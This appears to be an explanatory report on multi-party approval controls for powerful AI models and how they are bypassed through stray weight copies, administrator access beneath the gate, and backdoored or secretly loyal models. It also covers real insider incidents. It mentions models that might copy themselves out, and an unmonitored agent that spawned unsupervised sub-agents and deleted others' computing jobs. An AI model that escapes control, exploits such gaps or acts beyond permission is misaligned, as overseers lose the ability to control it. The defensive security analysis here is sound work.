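# Ways round multi-party approval of powerful AI: unsanctioned copies, hidden loyalties and insider access

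## When does multi-party approval control an AI model?

Multi-party approval of an AI model is a rule that several named people must agree before anyone uses the model in certain ways, copies it or changes it. Banks and armed forces have long used similar rules. Interest in applying them to AI comes largely from worry about concentrated power. Seizing power has always required soldiers, officials and other willing helpers, and a sufficiently capable model could replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) describes an extreme case in which one person controls millions of superintelligent systems, and recommends that AI developers make their security robust even against their own senior executives. Requiring consent from three out of five people would directly address the danger of someone seizing power this way only if nobody could get the model's help without asking them.

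A current AI model is a set of files containing its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and a comparatively small amount of software for using them. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which combine them with a user's request to compute an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can do this. A copy works as well as the original, and making one leaves the original intact.

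A developer that wants several people's approval therefore has to build a gate, a controlled channel through which people request uses of the model or changes to it. The gate requires a quorum, written k-of-n, which means that at least k of n named people must approve a request before it goes ahead. A 3-of-5 quorum prevents two corrupt approvers from passing a request on their own, while still allowing requests to be approved when two approvers are away. An ungated path is any way of using, copying or changing the model without the quorum's approval.

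### Two-person rules

The smallest useful quorum is two. A bank's safe-deposit box traditionally has two locks, and the customer holds one key while the bank holds the other. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the box as an everyday example of "separation of privilege". According to the paper, once different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Its other example is a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

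The nuclear version covers competence and access as well as numbers. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. The rule also covers the people who control entry to the zone, and they may not serve as the second person for somebody inside it. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone individual had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering occurred. The equivalent definition at the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, is the *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, under which no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset.

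The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone cleared for "Sigma 14" information from any two-person team that might give access to a weapon. This information concerns how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards and set off an unauthorised detonation. An AI company would probably find this separation hard to copy, since the engineers who maintain a software system are usually the ones who know how to get round its safeguards.

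A draft standard for AI developers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adopts part of the nuclear practice. It proposes that two authorised people approve privileged operations, especially those on a developer's most capable models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them, and that two people be present at all times in the rooms that house the hardware. SL5 is the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND and is meant for defence against the most capable states. The document is version 0.1, so it is evidence of what a group of security specialists thinks necessary, but little evidence of what any company now does.

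### What makes a check unavoidable

Computer scientists worked out the general condition more than fifty years ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and everyone who used it, which couldn't stop an attacker who was a legitimate user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's solution, a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

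Anderson added a corollary to the second requirement, and it matters a good deal for AI. If some programs have to be exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus that people have to trust, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave this idea its other standard name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also required a foolproof way of identifying who is behind each request, and were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

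The requirement that the system always invoke the check is hard to meet for an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts its behaviour) and research on the model's internal workings. A gate on the service that customers use covers only part of running the model. Staff do the rest of this work every day without passing through the gate. Recovery is especially difficult, because an engineer restoring a failed cluster from backup may be handling the weights while the approval software is itself down. A gate that checks only when a job begins also misses withdrawn approvals. If three approvers consent on Monday to a week-long job and one withdraws on Wednesday, the job will still run to the end.

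Whether the gate is tamper-proof depends on more people than the approvers. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether a user called O'Hara could in any way get at a certain file. To answer that, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. For a quorum, one has to check whether O'Hara can edit the list of approvers, lower the number of approvals required from three to one, issue a replacement key to a friend, or install a new version of the program that counts the approvals. People with such powers are privileged administrators. The term covers any person or program with the technical power to override or alter the systems the gate runs on, including contractors and a cloud provider's staff as well as the developer's employees.

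The size requirement is hard to satisfy because the check depends on more than the program that counts signatures. A program that counts three valid signatures can be short, but it runs on an operating system, and other software decides which jobs reach which chips. A fault in either can let a job run without its signatures being counted. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer of the day whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could test completely. Anderson thought that every other commercial system of the time was open to similar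 criticism.

Multi-party approval of AI can raise a version of this problem that Anderson did not face, because some developers may rely on the model itself to recognise and refuse unapproved requests. By Anderson's corollary, the model is then part of the security apparatus, and no one has a complete test for the billions of learned numbers it consists of.

Anderson stated openly that the reference monitor also depends on something else to identify every user reliably, physically guard the machine and its storage media, and protect the communication lines. These assumptions matter a great deal for weights, because someone who steals the storage medium never has to send the monitor a request.

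### Use, copying and modification

Anderson drew the permissions as a grid. Each row is a user or program, each column is something they might access, and each cell gives the kind of access allowed (read, write or execute). For model weights, these correspond roughly to copying, modifying and using the model. A rule such as "three of five people must approve" covers only one of these kinds of access and leaves the others unspecified.

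Use, copying and modification differ in what can follow from a single bad decision. If approvers wrongly allow one use, the model is misused once, and they can refuse the next request. If they wrongly allow one copy, they lose control over every later use of that copy, unless the place that receives it requires approval of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed controls that would follow information after its release, which they called putting strings on it, and reported that the computer systems attempting this were rare and incomplete. Modification changes the model that the other approvals cover. If approvers study a model in March and an engineer retrains it in May, their approval to use it in June applies to a model they have not studied. The person making the change need not be able to read what they alter, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted of stored information generally.

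A developer could sensibly set a higher approval threshold for copying and modifying a model than for routine use, but in practice these permissions tend to be hard to separate. Running a model on an ordinary server requires loading its weights into memory, and whoever controls the server can usually copy them. The SL5 draft's inclusion of cryptographic keys makes sense for a similar reason, since a person who obtains both the encrypted weights and the key can make a usable copy without asking to use the model.

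Different actions on the same system can require different numbers of people. Two people must be present to handle an American nuclear weapon, but the President has sole authority to decide to use one, according to the Department of Defense.

### The minimum over all paths

Suppose someone writes down every path by which a person could misuse the model, and for each path counts the smallest group of people whose cooperation completes it. Call the counts n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_m. Anyone planning a misuse is free to choose among the paths, so the number of people the whole arrangement really requires is

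N = min(n₁, n₂, …, n_m).

With a 3-of-5 quorum, the path through the gate has a count of three. If one administrator can copy the weights unaided, the copying path has a count of one, so N is one. Changing the quorum to 5-of-5 raises the gate's count to five but leaves N at one. The administrator can still act alone, however well the developer builds the gate.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives this reasoning a general form. An attack tree starts from a goal, such as opening a safe, and branches into ways of achieving it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed improperly. Where the branches are alternatives, the goal costs as much as the cheapest of them. Where several steps are all required, their costs add up. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows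 the combination. If the owner pays that person more, the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats for that amount instead.

Schneier adds up the costs of successive steps, but the number of people adds up only if each step needs someone different. A path that needs one approver's signature and one administrator's password takes only one person if the same engineer has both. A path could in principle need no people at all, because a program with an administrator's powers could complete it. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat.

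The minimum shows how many people must cooperate, but it is silent on how likely that is. For that one needs probabilities, and the ones that follow are invented to make the arithmetic visible. Suppose each of five approvers has a 5% chance of being corruptible over the life of the rule, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

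or about 0.12%. Now add twenty administrators, any one of whom can reach the weights alone, and suppose they are much more trustworthy, at 1% each. The chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − 0.99²⁰, which is about 18%.

| Arrangement | Through the quorum | Through the administrators | Either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-5 quorum; any 1 of 20 administrators suffices | 0.12% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
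| 4-of-5 quorum; any 1 of 20 administrators suffices | 0.003% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3-of-5 quorum; any 1 of 2 administrators suffices | 0.12% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 3-of-5 quorum; any 2 of 20 administrators must act together | 0.12% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Requiring a fourth signature makes the approval gate about forty times safer but lowers the total risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting the number of administrators from twenty to two lowers it by sixteen points. Better vetting could in theory reduce the risk as well, but each administrator's chance of corruption would have to fall to about 1 in 17,000 to bring the combined risk from all twenty down to that of the 3-of-5 quorum.

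The last row of the table comes from an argument about guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that hiring more guards can reduce security, partly because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed but replied that a larger force also makes it possible to have two people present wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. Bunn added that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. With the figures used here, making twenty administrators work in pairs does slightly better than dismissing eighteen of them.

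The risk depends on both how many people have to cooperate and how many are in a position to, so a designer who looks only at the first number can misjudge it. If any two of a hundred administrators could take the weights together, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least two are corruptible is about 26%. With a single, equally trustworthy administrator who has sole access, the chance is 1%, even though taking the weights requires only one person.

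### When people turn together

All of these figures hold only if people are corrupted independently of one another. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule failed because the thieves targeted both managers as part of the same plan.

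Suppose each approver in the example still has a 5% chance of being corrupted, but one of those five percentage points comes from an event that corrupts all five approvers at once, such as a threat or an order from a superior whom none of them will defy. The chance that at least three are corrupt rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Moving to 4-of-5 approval, which greatly reduced the risk when the approvers were independent, now lowers it only to 1.0%, and 5-of-5 leaves it there, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared event.

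Correlation among the administrators lowers the risk. If all twenty turn together or not at all, the chance that at least one turns drops from 18% to 1%. If the approvers are also fully correlated, the quorum becomes the more likely point of failure, at 5%. Real organisations presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. The most worrying case is probably one in which the same executive can pressure both groups, because the quorum and the protections against bypassing it would then fail for the same reason.

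Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes, published by RAND researchers in 1990, in which conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of cases. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated a group of insiders working together as a highly credible threat. The 10% is a share of crimes that happened, at facilities quite unlike an AI company, so it can't be used as the correlation in the arithmetic. But it is enough to show that independence is not a safe default assumption. The RAND research also found that guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That is a reason to count the people who run the protection among those who might defeat it, although it does not show that guards were unusually dishonest without knowing what share of the staff they made up.

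The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation should help against two colleagues who have come to collude over time. It would have done little to help the managers in Northern Ireland, and it doesn't protect against an order from above if everyone in the rotation reports to the same boss.

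### Three ways round the gate

The paths that bring the minimum down fall into three kinds, which leave different traces and call for different remedies.

In the first, someone obtains an unsanctioned copy, meaning a copy of the weights, or of a variant of the model, that the approval system does not cover. The gate may still work perfectly for the original, but Anderson's second requirement has failed because people are now using the model where nothing invokes the check. The people to count are those who had to cooperate to make the copy, since the holder needs nobody's approval after that. The gate's own records will contain no evidence of the copy. Evidence is most likely to exist in a record of the transfer and, later, wherever the copy runs, since a large model needs a lot of hardware.

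The second kind is access beneath the gate. The model stays where it is, and a privileged administrator either reaches it through the systems the gate depends on or alters the gate so that it accepts a request it should refuse. This is a failure of tamper-proofing. It may leave entries in the system's logs, but the person responsible can often edit those too. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of designs that rely on recording a breach instead of preventing it, because a clever attacker can undo the damage, including the stored record of the tampering.

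In the third kind, the model itself is compromised. Somebody has either given it a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition) or made it secretly loyal by training it to advance one actor's interests without disclosing this. Anderson called the equivalent danger in ordinary software a trap door, a concealed feature that a malicious user could activate to suspend the security controls. He concluded that everyone who designed or maintained the underlying system would need to be security-cleared and of the highest reliability.

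Of the three ways round multi-party approval, a compromised model is the hardest to assess by counting the people who must approve access, because the approval gate can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still fail in its purpose. The reference monitor was meant to limit each program to the authority of the user it runs for, but a secretly loyal model runs for someone else. The relevant number is how many people it took to shape the model's training, possibly long before the approvers had anything to decide. After that, the approvers grant the access themselves, and the log records requests that the quorum properly approved.

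## Have restrictions on AI models been bypassed in practice?

People have bypassed restrictions on AI models several times, and in most of the publicly known cases one person could probably have done it alone. As far as outsiders know, none of the developers had protected the model with a k-of-n quorum. The cases therefore don't test a quorum directly, but they are evidence about what one would have to rely on, such as contractors' accounts, engineers' everyday permissions and customers who hold their own copies.

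### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement. The group met in a private online forum, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in with that person's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models and had given Mythos Preview only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites.

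A leak at one company can lower the number of people needed to get round a restriction at another. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the Mercor leak to an earlier compromise of an open-source tool that Mercor used. The hackers who attacked Mercor need not have known the people who later reached Mythos Preview, and once the information was out, nobody had to persuade an employee to supply it.

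Anthropic gave its official account in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series assessing the dangers of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flaw had let a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a company's models. They then used models that their jobs did not involve. This access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

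Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. It contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the same figures. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. Almost all of the two-week exposure came before Anthropic knew about it.

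The press reports and the *Risk Report* probably describe the same event. Both place it at an outside vendor in April 2026, and both say it involved Mythos Preview and other models. The two weeks between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story also match the two weeks in Anthropic's account. If the path was already open when the model was announced, that would explain how the group could start using the model the same day.

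However, the accounts differ in some details. The press described one contractor's credentials and an online circle of friends, while Anthropic described a few contractors at more than one vendor and a flaw that yielded a key. The Next Web does not connect the incident with the group in Bloomberg's story. It is therefore unclear how many people were involved. One contractor's access was enough in the press account, and any one of the few who took part in Anthropic's account might also have managed alone.

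Anthropic also reviewed logs of the contractors' questions and concluded that the risk was low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that a weapons project was unlikely, but was more worried that someone had used the answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and it can pass on some of a model's ability without access to the weights, so an assurance that no weights were taken does not rule it out.

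### Two engineers and their employers' secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. Google restricted the technical documents about those systems to staff who needed them, including Ding. Prosecutors said he copied them between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NextShark's *Chinese engineer charged with stealing Google's AI trade secrets* (2024). During that period, a Chinese company offered him a post as chief technology officer, and he founded his own start-up in Shanghai. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

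Ding had pleaded not guilty, and at trial his defence disputed that the documents were secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. The 2024 charges described what he took as more than 500 files, while SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) describes it as more than 2,000 pages.

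Ding seems to have done the copying alone. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports prosecutors' claim that he later had a colleague scan his entry badge three times, in the week that an internal investigator confronted him, so that he would seem to be in the building. A log of badge scans shows only which badges were present, so a two-person rule that relied on it alone would accept one person carrying two badges.

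Google discovered the theft late and in stages. It learned about some of the uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after they began, and Ding told the investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google found out that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and told the FBI. The evidence was apparently already in Google's records, but until then nobody had a strong enough reason to look for it.

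The trade secrets in Ding's case concerned Google's specialised AI chips, other processors and networking equipment, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights. Such documents don't let anyone run a Google model, but they could help someone build the hardware that a large model needs. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products. John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's head of national security, said that Ding had abused his "privileged access", in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). That access was an engineer's ordinary permission to read documents, and Ding did not need an administrator's power to override the controls.

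Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, who became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Staff found it on 30 September 2026, about two days after he allegedly hid it. People regularly discussed unpublished research and dealings with governments in the room, which he had no permission to enter. Security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. One person could have planted the recorder alone, though the complaint also cites questions about building audio recorders that were asked from a chatbot account linked to his spouse. Alfozan has been charged but not convicted, and the case is still before the courts.

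Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not accused him of taking weights, and when they brought the charge they had not established that a foreign government was involved, as National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted. They have since told the court that he had dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of which might contain trade secrets, and that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities*. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. The judge has questioned whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

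If the people in a meeting also approve the use of a model, someone who hears a recording of the meeting could learn who is likely to object to a request and why, although the recording would not let them use the model. Approval rules usually put the approvers' identities and reasoning on record, and a designer may want to decide how much of that record other staff can see.

Neither engineer's case shows how many employees could have taken the weights themselves. The best public evidence on that is the testimony of William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities at the company would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is one former employee's account of the company's past security.

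If the account is right, an unusually large number of engineers could each have copied GPT-4's weights without anyone else's help. Suppose there were 300 of them, each with the 1% chance of being corruptible that the earlier example gave to administrators. The chance that at least one was corruptible would be 95%. Even at 0.1% each, it would be 26%. Yet no theft of the weights has come to light. Real engineers may be far more trustworthy than the example assumes, or the corruptible ones may have had no buyer and no reason to act. Someone may also have taken the weights and kept quiet.

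### Changes to Grok's instructions

The cases that come closest to a bypassed approval rule happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and none required copying a model. Its chatbot Grok, like most chatbots, receives standing instructions from its developer along with each user's message. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change how the model behaves for every user at once, without altering the weights.

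In February 2025, users noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company reversed the change. In May, the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

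A review process like this normally means that a second person looks at a change before it takes effect, which makes it a small quorum. xAI's description of the May case suggests that the person had some way to make the change live without a reviewer, rather than corrupting or deceiving one. The company never named the person or said how many people were involved. It promised additional checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, which implies that at least some of them previously could. It also began publishing the instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

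Both changes came to light because the public uses Grok. In February users could read the offending line, and in May thousands of people saw Grok's strange answers within hours. Far fewer people could have noticed a similar change to a model that only a few officials use, or an instruction written to apply only rarely.

### Two leaked models

Complete copies of restricted models have also leaked, although the best-known examples are old and the models were modest by current standards. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, by sending the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. One approved recipient could have done this alone, without breaking into Meta, but nobody has publicly established who did. Meta sent takedown notices to some of the sites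 that helped people download the weights, but copies continued to circulate.

A Mistral model leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of the French company Mistral's best model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed version of an older one, so the company's newer weights stayed private. Mensch added that it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise and trace a published copy of its model but doesn't stop anyone from running it.

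In both cases the developer had approved the transfer that made the leak possible. Even if a quorum at Meta had voted unanimously to send the weights to each of those researchers, the weights would still have leaked.

### What the developer could still undo

The cases differ most in what remained possible after the discovery.

| Case | What the person gained | People needed | First sign | Could the developer reverse it? |
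| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, without a copy | One, on the press account | Outside tip | Yes, by closing the path, but any saved answers remain |
| Ding, 2022–23 | Hardware secrets, without weights | One | Company learned of uploads | No |
| Alfozan, 2026 (alleged) | Recordings of meetings | Unclear; one could suffice | Staff found the recorder | No, for anything already heard |
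| Grok, February and May 2025 | A change to behaviour | One in February; unknown in May | Users noticed | Yes, by restoring the instructions |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Full copies of the weights | Unknown; one recipient would suffice | Public posting | No |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of older weights | One | Public posting | No |

Only unauthorised use and the changes to Grok's instructions ended when the developer acted. But a bypass can still matter even if nobody takes the weights. A person who secretly uses a model for two weeks may get everything they wanted from it, and a person who changes its instructions can affect millions of users.

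Several people in the table were not employees of the developer. The Mythos Preview contractors worked for vendors, and the Mistral leaker worked for a customer. An approval scheme that counts only a company's own staff as possible insiders would miss both. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in the *Risk Report* that roughly 50,000 people had access through its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. Vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor.

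### Bypasses that nobody has found

All the bypasses above were discovered, most of them because the people responsible were indiscreet. The users of Mythos Preview shared their access with friends, one of whom may have talked to a journalist. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers published what they had. Someone changed the instructions of Grok, a chatbot that answers in public. A person who copied a model for private use, told nobody and ran it on their own hardware would have left none of these signs.

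For this reason, the known cases can't be used to estimate how often bypasses happen. There are seven, counting the two Grok changes separately and including the allegations against Alfozan. If people eventually discover half of all bypasses, seven known cases imply about 14 in total. If they discover one in twenty, the total is about 140. There is no evidence in the record for which is closer. It is also impossible to tell from these cases which kind of bypass is most common, because people will almost certainly notice a leak on a public website but may never notice a quiet copy.

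A large gap in safeguards went unnoticed at Anthropic even though the company was looking for problems. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched them off, along with the logging that would have recorded flagged conversations. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. It was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider those platforms as a source of risk.

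Anthropic still had the conversations, so it ran one of its models over every message that people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, provided the model flagged the right conversations, but it isn't evidence about gaps for which nobody kept the transcripts. Anthropic concluded that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

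Staff discovered another incident in the *Risk Report* by luck. As thezvi recounts, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent could start further agents, which ran unmonitored and did not ask permission for their actions. Staff noticed because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. They might not have noticed if it had done something equally unauthorised but less disruptive.

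The record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic chose to publish these failures, and The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Comparing companies by their known incidents would therefore penalise the one that reported most. The same problem arises within a company. Contractors and junior engineers appear in the record partly because their employers had strong reasons to investigate them, whereas a senior executive who used a model without approval might also decide what the company investigates and discloses.

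Failed attempts are mostly missing from the public record too. If an engineer asks a colleague to approve an improper copy and the colleague refuses, people outside the company may never learn that the rule worked.

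## How do unsanctioned copies arise, and can they be prevented?

Most copies of an AI model exist because its developer needs them. Its staff make many while training, testing and selling the model, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with a copy that the developer had deliberately sent to someone. If the approval rule doesn't cover one of these copies, people who have it can use the model without approval and without stealing anything. Developers can make unsanctioned copies much rarer by storing weights in fewer places and limiting how fast data can leave them. The strongest versions of these defences are expensive and mostly still proposals, and they do nothing about a copy that has already leaked.

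### Where the copies come from

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of the chips fail. To avoid starting again, engineers have the system save the weights at regular intervals. Each saved version, or checkpoint, is a working model, and one from the last days of training is nearly as capable as the finished model. A developer that keeps one checkpoint for each week of a 13-week run, with two backups of each, has 39 sets of weights before anyone has used the model.

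Researchers then make copies of their own. They fine-tune variants for particular jobs and compress the model so that it runs more cheaply. They may also keep a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model could do without that training. A misuser would probably want that version most, and a rule written for the customers' model may not cover it.

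Developers lose track of some of these copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, says that a research team may keep a local copy that the security team doesn't know about. Nobody may know about a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. Lisa Thiergart, first author of the SL5 draft, said in a talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected the practice to decline.

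Releasing the model creates still more copies. To serve many customers at once, the developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several regions and sometimes in a cloud company's data centres. The developer may also let another organisation run a copy on its own premises, managed by its own administrators.

Most of the evidence that stray copies are dangerous comes from data other than AI models. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people. Attackers also reached Uber's user data through backups that the company kept in a less secure environment. Better protection for the main database would not have prevented either breach.

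### How an authorised copy falls outside the rule

Suppose an approval rule requires three of five named people to approve any use of Model A on the production cluster. The developer also keeps a legitimate backup of Model A in another city. An engineer could restore that backup, unaltered, onto a research cluster and start asking the model questions without breaking the rule, which covers only the production cluster.

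Rules also go out of date, and copies can outlast the permission to hold them. A rule that names only Model A doesn't cover Model A.1, the version produced by two weeks of fine-tuning. A cloud company may still hold a snapshot of the weights after its contract ends, and a copy approved for a researcher's one-week experiment may still exist a year later.

A better rule covers the weights and anything derived from them, wherever they are. It has to define "derived". Fine-tuned and compressed versions should clearly count, since the model that leaked from Mistral's customer was compressed. A model distilled from Model A's answers is a harder case, since it contains none of the original weights.

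### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, which ranks protection for model weights by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires for copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, with either a block on stray copies or regular searches for them |
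| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, and several people's approval for each new full copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

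The important step for an approval rule is from SL2 to SL3. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level. It uses "insiders" mainly to mean the company's own employees. It covers outside firms separately, with measures that deny third-party services access to the weights and keep the weights off machines shared with other organisations.

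The SL3 benchmark also requires something close to a quorum for copying. Each time staff want to make full copies, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve a fixed number. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

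RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from the US government's standard catalogue of security measures, against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are meant to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders, and RAND thinks a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. Because these are recommendations, they don't show how well any particular company protects its weights. SL3 is also not meant to stop a capable state. The 2024 report listed 38 attack methods, eight of which were probably feasible only for state-level operations.

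### Listing the copies and keeping fewer

A developer can't apply an approval rule to copies it has lost track of, so the first defence is an inventory. A useful entry would give the copy's location, purpose and deletion deadline, the person responsible for it, and the approval rule that covers it. A missing rule would point to a way of using the model without approval. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies inside the company's network, if the developer regularly searches for copies that break its storage rules. At SL3, employees can no longer make copies on their own. An inventory lists only copies that someone has recorded or found, and deliberately hidden ones are much harder to detect.

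The next step is to hold weights in fewer places, which RAND called a prerequisite for many other controls. In the earlier administrator example, if five administrators work at each location, cutting ten locations to three lowers the chance that at least one administrator is corruptible from about 39% to 14%. However, using fewer locations gives the developer less protection against losing the model in a fire or a failure, and may slow service for distant customers.

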